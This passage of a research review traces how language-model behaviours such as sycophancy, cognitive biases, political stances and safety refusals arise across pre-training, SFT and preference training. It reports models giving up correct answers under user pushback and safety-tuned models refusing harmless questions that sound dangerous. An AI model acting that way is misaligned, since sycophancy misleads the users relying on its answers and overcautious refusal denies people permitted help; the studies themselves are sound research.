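In the first row, Olmo 3's rate of giving way more than doubled, even though both Qwen models give way less often than Olmo 3 did before the training. The larger Qwen model gives way 11 times as often as the smaller one, and DPO transferred this difference to Olmo 3. In the third row, Olmo 3 learned to prefer responses from a Llama model that gives way twice as often as it did itself, but it then gave way less often because the rejected model gives way even more often than the Llama model. Across the experiments, the logarithm of the ratio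 between the preferred and rejected models' rates accounts for about 76 percent of the variance in the student's rate.

The last two rows do not fit. Qwen3 14B gives way slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, but Olmo 3's rate doubled when the 14B model's responses were preferred and halved when the 4B model's were. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because in the Olmo 2 rows preferring the smaller model's responses raised the rate. Perhaps training on the pairs also passes on some other difference between strong and weak models, such as how much the user's latest message affects their responses, but Blank and colleagues did not test this.

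The contrast between preferred and rejected responses matters more than the preferred responses themselves. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the preferred responses alone, with ordinary SFT, raised the rate to only 21 percent. Six methods besides DPO that learn from both kinds of response raised it to between 32 and 45 percent, at least as much as DPO did.

A developer can't solve the problem by removing a few bad examples, either. Blank and colleagues picked out the pairs most likely to be responsible, using a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, but removing as many as 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. Yet 75,000 pairs drawn at random from those written by the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect. Whatever causes the sycophancy seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

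### Separating influence from firmness

The studies so far measure sycophancy by counting changed answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this count conflates how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how strongly the model favoured its original answer. The paper measures the two separately in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, using multiple-choice questions with and without an added claim such as "I think the answer is B".

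They start from the probabilities the model gives to the options. If $a$ is the model's own answer and $b$ is the option the user suggests, the gap is the model's lead for its own answer:

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_{\text{before}}-\text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The push is the amount by which the claim reduces the lead. A flip occurs when $b$ becomes the model's most probable answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original lead. In the following invented example, two models initially rank the correct answer, C, as most probable, and a user suggests B.

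| | Probability of C and B before | Gap before | Probability of C and B after | Gap after | Push | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% and 20% | 1.10 | 30% and 50% | −0.51 | 1.61 | Yes |
| Finished assistant | 96% and 1% | 4.56 | 88% and 11% | 2.08 | 2.48 | No |

The claim moved the assistant further than the base model, but the assistant kept its answer only because its lead was larger. Counting flips would therefore make the base model look sycophantic and the assistant robust. For a fair comparison, Yao and colleagues sorted the questions that each model answered correctly into five groups by the size of this lead, and compared models at similar leads.

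Post-training made the models much firmer. It multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, while accuracy on most of the datasets changed by only a few points. A firmer model is also harder to correct when it is wrong, so a low flip rate isn't necessarily good.

Base models already respond to the claim when it appears in the prompt before the question. A professor's claim affects their answers more than one from a stranger who is "almost always" wrong. Yao and colleagues chose ten such comparisons and checked whether each finished model ranked the sources in the same order as its base model. The order matched in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that this deference comes from pre-training.

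Mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim, so much of the apparent deference is a response to seeing the letter. In the base models, a claim from the professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. In the post-trained versions of Olmo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, it added two to four units, although post-training changed little in the Llama models. Pre-training set the order of the sources' influence, and some post-training recipes greatly increased that influence. Recent base models may also have learned part of this from assistant conversations in their training data.

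However, other evidence also points to an early origin. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which compares 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, reports that another team tracked Olmo 2's response to a suggested answer throughout pre-training. The response appeared within the first few billion of the trillions of tokens that such a model is trained on.

Yao and colleagues got a different result when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models they could test mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept firm ones. Every post-trained model gave up its answers more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness. The finished models gave up even their firmest answers between 6 and 52 percent of the time. The behaviour was already present after SFT. In Tulu 3 it was strongest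 at that point and DPO reduced it, but in Olmo 2 it grew with each training stage.

If the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to B on 61 to 100 percent of the questions. Most of them gave up firm answers almost as readily as doubtful ones. Olmo 2 gave up every one of its firmest answers at every stage of post-training. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up a doubtful answer more readily than a firm one. Qwen 2.5's finished model did give up doubtful answers more readily, and it kept about three quarters of its firmest ones.

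### How far the results fit together

Two studies of Olmo 3 7B, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Blank and colleagues, came to opposite conclusions about DPO. Much of the difference comes from whether the user's objection names a wrong answer. Every objection in SycEval does, but those behind Blank and colleagues' main result do not. Blank and colleagues also tested six objections that name a wrong answer, and report the results in an appendix.

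| Model | Gives way when the user names no alternative | Gives way when the user names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tulu 3 after DPO on pairs written by the two Qwen models | 27.0% | 59.7% |

When the user names a wrong option, Olmo 3 gives way almost every time after SFT, so DPO can hardly raise the rate. The rise from 12 to 32 percent appears only when the user objects without offering another answer. Blank and colleagues write that the wording of the objection does not affect their findings, because the models rank mostly the same either way. But a researcher who had used only objections that name a wrong option would have concluded, like Yang and colleagues, that SFT was responsible.

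After the training with reversed labels, Olmo 3 gave way to only 0.6 percent of the objections that name no alternative but to 82 percent of those that name one, so it had not learned to stand by correct answers in general. Its accuracy on the full set of questions also fell from 56 to 39 percent, partly because it had picked up the small Qwen model's wordy style and often ran out of space before giving an answer.

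The results for Tulu 3 are the best evidence that the studies are compatible. Yang and colleagues challenged the model's factual answers and found that DPO reduced the rate at which it gave way from 50.9 to 45.1 percent. Blank and colleagues found a fall with both kinds of objection, and Yao and colleagues also found that DPO made the model less likely to give way. The three groups used different questions and scoring methods, but they agree that preference training made Tulu 3 slightly better at keeping correct answers.

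The last row of the table shows why Olmo 3 behaved differently. The Tulu developers took their preferred and rejected responses from many models and had GPT judge them. When Blank and colleagues replaced these with responses from the large and the small Qwen model, keeping the prompts and the SFT checkpoint, DPO more than doubled the rate at which Tulu 3 gave way to a plain objection. The effect of DPO on sycophancy therefore depends on where the preference pairs come from. The same training made Tulu 3 less likely to follow a wrong option that the user named, so a single dataset can increase one kind of sycophancy while reducing another.

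In Yang and colleagues' test, however, Tulu 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8 to 92.0 percent during DPO, so DPO did not reduce sycophancy in general. Correcting a user about arithmetic and disagreeing about politics may depend on different parts of the training data.

The distinction Yao and colleagues draw between prompts and conversations explains less of the conflict. SycEval covers both situations, with half of its wrong claims placed before the question and half after the model's answer, but Yang and colleagues report a single rate for the two. Yao and colleagues also tested Olmo 2, not Olmo 3, so we don't know whether DPO made Olmo 3 easier to influence, less firm, or both. In Olmo 2, firmness grew at every stage. If the same is true of Olmo 3, its answers became easier to overturn even though its firmness increased.

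The evidence on base models in conversation is mixed. Yao and colleagues had to leave out Olmo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Llama 3.1's base model mostly kept its answer after a plain objection, but when the user named an alternative, it gave way about half the time, however firm its answer was. Yang and colleagues report a similar figure, 59 percent, for the same model. Yao and colleagues also cite another 2026 study in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers even after a plain objection. The claim that post-training creates all of this behaviour is therefore too strong, although post-training clearly increases it in the models that Yao and colleagues could compare.

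The dispute from 2022 and 2023 also remains partly unresolved. Yao and colleagues suggest that the Anthropic team found sycophancy in base models because it tested opinions stated in the prompt, but the blogger used the same kind of question and found almost none in OpenAI's base models. Yang and colleagues tested three base models, which agreed with the user 71 to 72 percent of the time. That is clearly more often than OpenAI's base models did, but well below the 92 to 94 percent for the finished versions of the same three models. Base models evidently differ in how much they agree with users, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the pre-training data that might explain why.

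## Values and cognitive biases: exchanging the fine-tuning data between models

Following one model from stage to stage shows when a behaviour appears, but not whether a different base model would behave the same way after the same fine-tuning. To find that out, researchers need to fine-tune at least two base models on each of at least two datasets.

### The crossed design

Suppose researchers fine-tune each of two base models, A and B, on each of two datasets, 1 and 2, and score the four finished models for some tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores below are invented.

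| Where the tendency comes from | A, dataset 1 | A, dataset 2 | B, dataset 1 | B, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| The combination | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In the last row, dataset 1 brings out the tendency in A but not in B, so predicting the score requires knowing both the base model and the dataset. Real scores also vary by chance, for instance with the order of the training examples, so researchers repeat each combination with several random seeds.

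This design only explains differences between models. If A and B both learned a tendency from similar web text, all four finished models would have it, just as they would if both datasets taught it. "Base model" also covers every difference between A and B, including architecture and size as well as pre-training text.

### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, applied this design to cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. An example is the framing effect, where people prefer a treatment described as having a 90 percent survival rate to one described as having a 10 percent mortality rate. Developers don't train these biases into a model deliberately, but the model learns them and they shape its answers.

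Itzhak and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and Google's T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and Google had fine-tuned T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each base model on each dataset separately, with three seeds, producing 12 models. They tested 32 biases by asking each question in a neutral version and in one designed to trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model decides what share of some equipment to allocate, and the second version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74 percent. If the model chooses 40 percent in the neutral version and 60 percent in the other, its score is (60 − 40)/60 = 0.33. A negative score means the model moved in the opposite direction.

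The table gives the average scores over three seeds for four of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias (seeking information that can't affect the decision) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

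The framing effect and belief bias depend on the base model, while loss aversion depends on the fine-tuning data. Information bias is high only when T5 is trained on Flan, although the scores for this bias vary a lot between seeds.

To summarise all 32 biases, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and asked which way of grouping the points fits best. They used the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance $a$ to the others in its own group with its average distance $b$ to the other group:

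$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups, and 0 means no separation. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The base model therefore matters more than the data, but even grouping by base model separates the models only weakly. On average, two models with the same base are 1.18 apart and two with different bases are 1.33 apart.

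The paper's appendix lists the scores of all 12 models, so we can also calculate how much of the variation the base model and the fine-tuning data each account for. The last column shows what we would expect if neither had any effect.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 9% |
| Fine-tuning data | 13% | 9% |
| Particular combination of the two | 11% | 9% |
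| Random seed | 56% | 73% |

More than half of the variation comes from the seed. For example, three copies of T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring their own group. The framing effect and belief bias together account for about two fifths of the base model's share. The researchers included belief bias because the original OLMo and T5 assistants differed on it. The paper's conclusion that pre-training is the main source of these biases holds when pre-training is compared with fine-tuning data, but neither predicts a single model's bias scores very well.

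The training method may also have biased the result towards the base models. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation instead of full fine-tuning, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Google's own fully fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50 on belief bias, compared with an average of 0.10 for the copies, so the reduced training probably understated Flan's effect. The researchers therefore also tested six fully fine-tuned models that other groups had built on Llama 2 and Mistral. Grouping these by base model again fitted better than grouping them by data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014. However, six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible grouping would arise by chance one time in ten.

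### How a model's stances change during post-training

Stances on contested questions behave differently. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked them through SFT and preference training, using 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The average probabilities form the model's value profile on that topic. For each stance, the "drift magnitude" is the change in its average probability over a training stage. If the average probability of a neutral stance rises from 30 to 68 percent, the drift magnitude is 0.38, or 38 points.

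The researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on WildChat, whose answers come largely from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and on Alpaca, for which an older OpenAI model wrote both the instructions and the answers. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the share of its answers on immigration that were neutral by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but the supportive share by 15. The Qwen models shifted in similar directions.

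These shifts match the data. In samples on the same topics, 72 percent of the WildChat conversations were neutral, and 67 percent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions. Much of the neutrality that the models learned in SFT therefore comes from GPT-3.5's refusals to take sides, which OpenAI had presumably trained it to make.

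Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that omits the frozen copy of the starting model and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin. They conclude that preference training rarely changes the values set by SFT. This fits many of their results, but not all. On immigration, SimPO with UltraFeedback raised the supportive share by 18 points, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had. On climate change, SimPO with UltraFeedback raised the supportive share by 27 points, and PPO raised it by 20.

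Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar pattern in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming it applies to other model families.

### Weak data or a weak method

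Preference training might leave a model's values unchanged because the method can't change them, or because the training data contain too little difference in values to learn from. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the data were the cause. In most pairs from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected responses take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or style. If 60 percent of the preferred answers about immigration are supportive, and so are 60 percent of the rejected ones, training doesn't reward the model for becoming more or less supportive.

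To test this, the researchers had a large Qwen model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one condition they marked the supportive answers as preferred, and in the other they marked the opposed answers as preferred. The table shows how many percentage points the share of the preferred stance rose or fell in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| SFT data | Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
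|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Immigration | Supportive | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| WildChat | Immigration | Opposed | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| WildChat | Abortion | Supportive | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| WildChat | Abortion | Opposed | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Alpaca | Immigration | Supportive | +7 | +28 | +6 |
| Alpaca | Immigration | Opposed | +37 | +26 | −2 |
| Alpaca | Abortion | Supportive | +11 | +41 | +14 |
| Alpaca | Abortion | Opposed | +35 | +68 | +7 |

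Preference training can evidently change a model's values a great deal when the two responses in each pair clearly differ in values. DPO moved the model trained on WildChat from mostly neutral answers about abortion to mostly supportive or mostly opposed ones, depending only on which response was labelled as preferred.

The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT, because its objective penalises moving away from the starting model. Lowering that penalty did let PPO change values more. But PPO also moved the Alpaca-trained model 35 to 37 points towards opposition, and on immigration its effect was larger than DPO's. PPO may have changed the Alpaca-trained model more because it can only reinforce answers that a model already gives, and the WildChat-trained model seldom took a position. The Alpaca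 figures are uncertain, because the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models, so at least one set must be wrong.

The researchers also trained with DPO at 20 times the learning rate they used for PPO and SimPO. A higher learning rate makes each training step change the weights more, so some of DPO's apparent strength may come from this setting. They took the settings for each method from earlier work as good practice, which makes the comparison realistic but doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

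Developers do not normally use human-written or synthetic prompts with artificially opposed answers, so it matters whether real preference data can have the same effect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six existing datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs of responses in which one clearly fitted a particular value better. They found enough pairs for 49 of the 66 values taken from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. For each of these values, they trained four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families with DPO on 4,000 pairs, after a short SFT stage on examples unrelated to any of the values. The training consistently moved the models towards the chosen value.

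Ordinary preference datasets therefore contain pairs that can change a model's values, but these pairs are probably too few, or conflict with each other too much, to have much effect when a model is trained on the whole dataset. The SFT stage that Liu and colleagues used may also have made the change easier, because it left the models without a strong value profile for DPO to overcome.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) attributes the problem to how developers collect the responses. Language models answer value-laden questions so similarly that, even when the responses come from several models, they vary too little for people to express different values by choosing between them. The paper reports that differing preferences are hard to learn from such data, whether by prompting, DPO-style training or reinforcement learning.

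If removing a preference stage leaves a model's values unchanged, this shows only that the dataset used in that stage did not change them. The same algorithm might have changed them with a different dataset. Training may also have an effect even when the preferred and rejected responses take a similar stance. The sycophancy experiments with Olmo 3 showed that when one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, DPO can pass on a tendency that is barely visible in the text. UltraFeedback uses responses from many models, so their tendencies may largely cancel out.

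### Why the two studies do not conflict

Itzhak and colleagues emphasise pre-training and Bhatia and colleagues emphasise SFT, but the two studies compared different things. Bhatia and colleagues measured how a model changed after pre-training, and explicitly left the influence of pre-training for later work. Itzhak and colleagues compared base models with each other, and their study had no preference stage.

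Judged by a before-and-after comparison, SFT would seem to play a large role in the cognitive biases too. On belief bias, the OLMo base model scored 0.04 and its original fine-tuned version −0.32, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. The biases were barely visible before fine-tuning, but their direction depended on the base model. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by assuming that pre-training creates latent biases that fine-tuning brings out, though they did not look for these biases inside the models.

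The traits differ too. Bhatia and colleagues' SFT experiment also crossed two model families with two datasets, and its results followed the dataset. Llama and Qwen both became more neutral on immigration after WildChat and more supportive after Alpaca. WildChat contains many refusals to take sides, which a model can copy directly, whereas neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was written to teach a model how to respond to a misleading number. A plausible reading is that fine-tuning data determine the behaviours they directly demonstrate, and that the base model has more influence on the rest. This is at most a tendency, since loss aversion also followed the dataset.

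The way researchers measure a trait can also make one training stage look more important. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested social stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to two sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In the 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes formed mostly within the first 7 percent of pre-training, as the model learned which words tend to occur together. It then stayed nearly constant through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

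This test measures the probability a model assigns to text, which is what pre-training trains. A finished assistant might decline to describe Italians as lazy and still give the higher probability to a sentence that does. Yahia and colleagues also tried a test based on the models' answers, but early checkpoints often failed to give valid ones. Their results are therefore good evidence that associations from pre-training survive post-training, but not of how often a finished assistant expresses them.

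### Political leanings

Many studies find that language models lean left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this lean in the training data. They used language models to classify samples from each stage of Olmo 3's training as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also compared the stances in the data on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, with the model's stances at the same stage.

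| Olmo 3 data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Mid-training | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| SFT | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| DPO | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished model, though less consistently. The post-training data contain less political text than the pre-training data, but that text is much more one-sided.

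The high correlations don't establish which stage is responsible, because they are based on only eight issues and the stances on them are similar in all the datasets. Even pre-training datasets from unrelated models correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so Olmo 3 would probably also correlate strongly with data it was not trained on. The ratio for the DPO data is also hard to interpret, because Ceron and colleagues did not compare preferred with rejected responses.

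Comparisons of base and finished models suggest that post-training often makes a model less willing to take a political position. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), the share of neutral answers rose from 3 to 22 percent between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Gemma model, from 0 to 11 percent for Llama and from 5 to 16 percent for Qwen. WildChat had a similar effect on stances. A model that gives more neutral answers may still lean the same way when it does take a position, so researchers need to report neutrality and political lean separately.

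Experiments that change the training text give stronger evidence of cause than any of these correlations. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. In simulated debates, the Wikipedia version adopted the views of left-leaning users 13.1 percentage points more often than those of right-leaning users. The original model also leaned this way. The Grokipedia version adopted left-leaning users' views 1.2 points less often than right-leaning users' views. The experiment doesn't show where Qwen's original lean came from, but further training on Grokipedia articles was enough to remove it.

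## How little fine-tuning is enough to produce a constraint

The preference experiments above used thousands of response pairs to change a model's stances. Some constraints need much less data, and many researchers see this as a sign that pre-training had already supplied them. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the general idea the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

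### A thousand examples

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, using SFT and no preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. In 65 percent of comparisons, human judges found the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43 percent.

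Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and each was paired with a full or partial refusal that included an explanation. After training, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address but was more likely to answer unsafely when the malicious intent was only implied. Zhou and colleagues report no results on these prompts for the base model or for a version trained without the 13 examples, so we can't tell how much those examples contributed.

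### Prompting instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to do without fine-tuning. They first had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", but they also included "cannot", "sorry" and other words that introduce a refusal or a warning.

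A high rate of agreement can be misleading for refusals. Suppose a chat model writes a 100-token refusal that begins "I cannot", and the base model differs only in the first two tokens, where it would have written "Sure, here". The models agree on 98 percent of the tokens, even though one refuses and the other would help. The base model is always given the chat model's earlier words, so the comparison shows whether it can continue a refusal, not whether it would start one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) likewise reports that base models become less harmful when researchers start the models' answers with a refusal phrase.

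Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt containing general instructions and a few sample answers in the style of an assistant. ChatGPT rated the safety of the responses to 200 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | No instructions or samples | Instructions and samples | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.57 | 4.29 with three samples, 4.97 with eight | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.50 | 4.88 with one sample, 4.96 with three | 5.00 |

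The only sample given to the 70B model was about renewable energy, so the model scored 4.88 without being shown a refusal. But Lin and colleagues had also instructed it to be harmless and told it that it could refuse controversial requests. The base model could apply this rule once they had supplied it. When they gave the 7B model plain sample answers and no such instructions, its score rose only to 1.97.

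These results seem to conflict with the red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues, in which 14 sample conversations made a model no harder to attack. But the two studies used different models and tests. Ganguli's crowdworkers could adapt their attacks during a conversation, whereas Lin and colleagues used a fixed list of prompts.

Prompting also works less well in longer conversations. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used the same prompt on the base GPT-4 model and scored its general helpfulness out of 10. The base model scored 7.96 on the first question and 5.04 on the follow-up, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the finished GPT-4. Part of the gap arose because the sample conversations in the prompt had only one turn. With two-turn samples, Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

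### A few hundred safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the number of safety examples while keeping the rest of the fine-tuning data the same. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, plus up to 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers. GPT-3.5 wrote these answers, most of which were refusals.

Without the safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Adding a few hundred examples, about 3 percent of the data, made it much safer and hardly changed its scores on general benchmarks. But LLaMA's base model refused about half of the harmful requests in the 2024 experiment described earlier. Training on Alpaca may therefore have suppressed some refusals, which the safety examples then restored. The two studies used different requests and scoring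 methods, so this is only a possibility.

Teaching the model when not to refuse was harder. With 2,000 safety examples, it was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Safety examples written as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", also gave less protection than examples written as instructions when the model was given a harmful instruction, such as a request to write a guide to breaking in.

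### Training on responses alone

In that experiment the model could learn which requests to refuse, because each refusal was paired with a harmful request. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested training without the requests. Each training example contained only a marker for the assistant's turn and a response, and the model received users' requests only during testing. Human evaluators judged 97 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to ordinary instructions acceptable after it was trained on Alpaca's responses alone. They judged 5 percent acceptable for the base model and 99 percent for a model trained on requests and responses together.

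The researchers then added up to 500 of Bianchi and colleagues' refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses. The table shows the share of unsafe requests that each model refused, averaged over four tests, when the ordinary responses came from Alpaca.

| Base model | Responses only, no refusals added | Responses only, 500 refusals | With requests, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 88% | 92% |
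| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 49% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 45% | 90% |

Gemma 2 9B learned to refuse nearly as well from responses alone as from complete examples, but the other three models did not. The results also depended on the source of the ordinary responses. When these came from LIMA's dataset, Llama refused more unsafe requests after training on responses alone (85 percent) than after training on complete examples (77 percent), while Gemma 2 2B hardly improved.

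The models' refusals increased more for unsafe requests than for harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, refusals of unsafe requests rose by 46 percentage points, while refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose by 15 points, from 17 to 32 percent. The refusals in the training data usually gave a reason, such as illegality or harm to people, so the model could learn the policy from them. It must have relied on what it learned in pre-training to recognise which requests the policy covered.

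Suppose a base model refuses a request for bomb instructions 5 percent of the time and a request for a cake recipe 0.1 percent of the time. If training on refusals multiplies the odds of refusing any request by 50, the model will refuse the first request 72 percent of the time and the second 5 percent. In this hypothetical case, fine-tuning makes refusal more likely in general, but the model's tendency to refuse one request more than the other comes from pre-training.

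That difference may come from chatbots' refusals in the pre-training data rather than from ordinary web text. An and colleagues checked their central result on OLMo-7B, whose developers report that its pre-training data contains no text in the chat format used for the tests. This makes it less likely that the models had simply memorised the format, but it doesn't rule out refusals posted online in other formats.

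### Measuring how much has to be added

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge" and "style" are vague. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model can gain from retraining its output layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason for that restriction. They instead measure how much information someone has to add to a model before it performs a task well. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they define two quantities:

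$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The task complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target. A second measure is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model with weights $\theta$, without counting the model's size towards the program's length. The hypothesis is that for many useful tasks the task complexity is large and the second measure is small.

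To answer 72 percent of school mathematics problems correctly, a program without a language model would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a solution, so it would presumably be very long. With the pre-trained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, scored 72.2 percent. Programs this short mostly load the model and place a few worked examples before each new problem. The researchers use the model to compress the examples, so text to which it gives a high probability adds few bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10.

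Reaching the best score that the researchers could get from a pre-trained model usually took a much longer program.

| Pre-trained model | Task | Best score | Program length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Mathematics | 67.6% | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo 3 7B | Following instructions | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B | Mathematics | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

After post-training, the models scored higher, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) brought little further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues summarise this as a drop in program length from megabytes or gigabytes to less than a kilobyte. In their interpretation, post-training makes abilities from pre-training much easier to reach.

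The size of the drop is uncertain. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so every figure is an upper limit. The 545-byte program proves that a short program exists for that score, but there may also be a program shorter than 6.2 gigabytes that the researchers didn't find. The post-training data also included the training problems for both tests, which may explain part of the drop. The main tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the results don't measure how much information a model needs to learn to refuse.

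### Gains from more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that a small dataset does not bring out everything fine-tuning can achieve. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples and found that performance $P$ follows a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. In mathematics, formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling.

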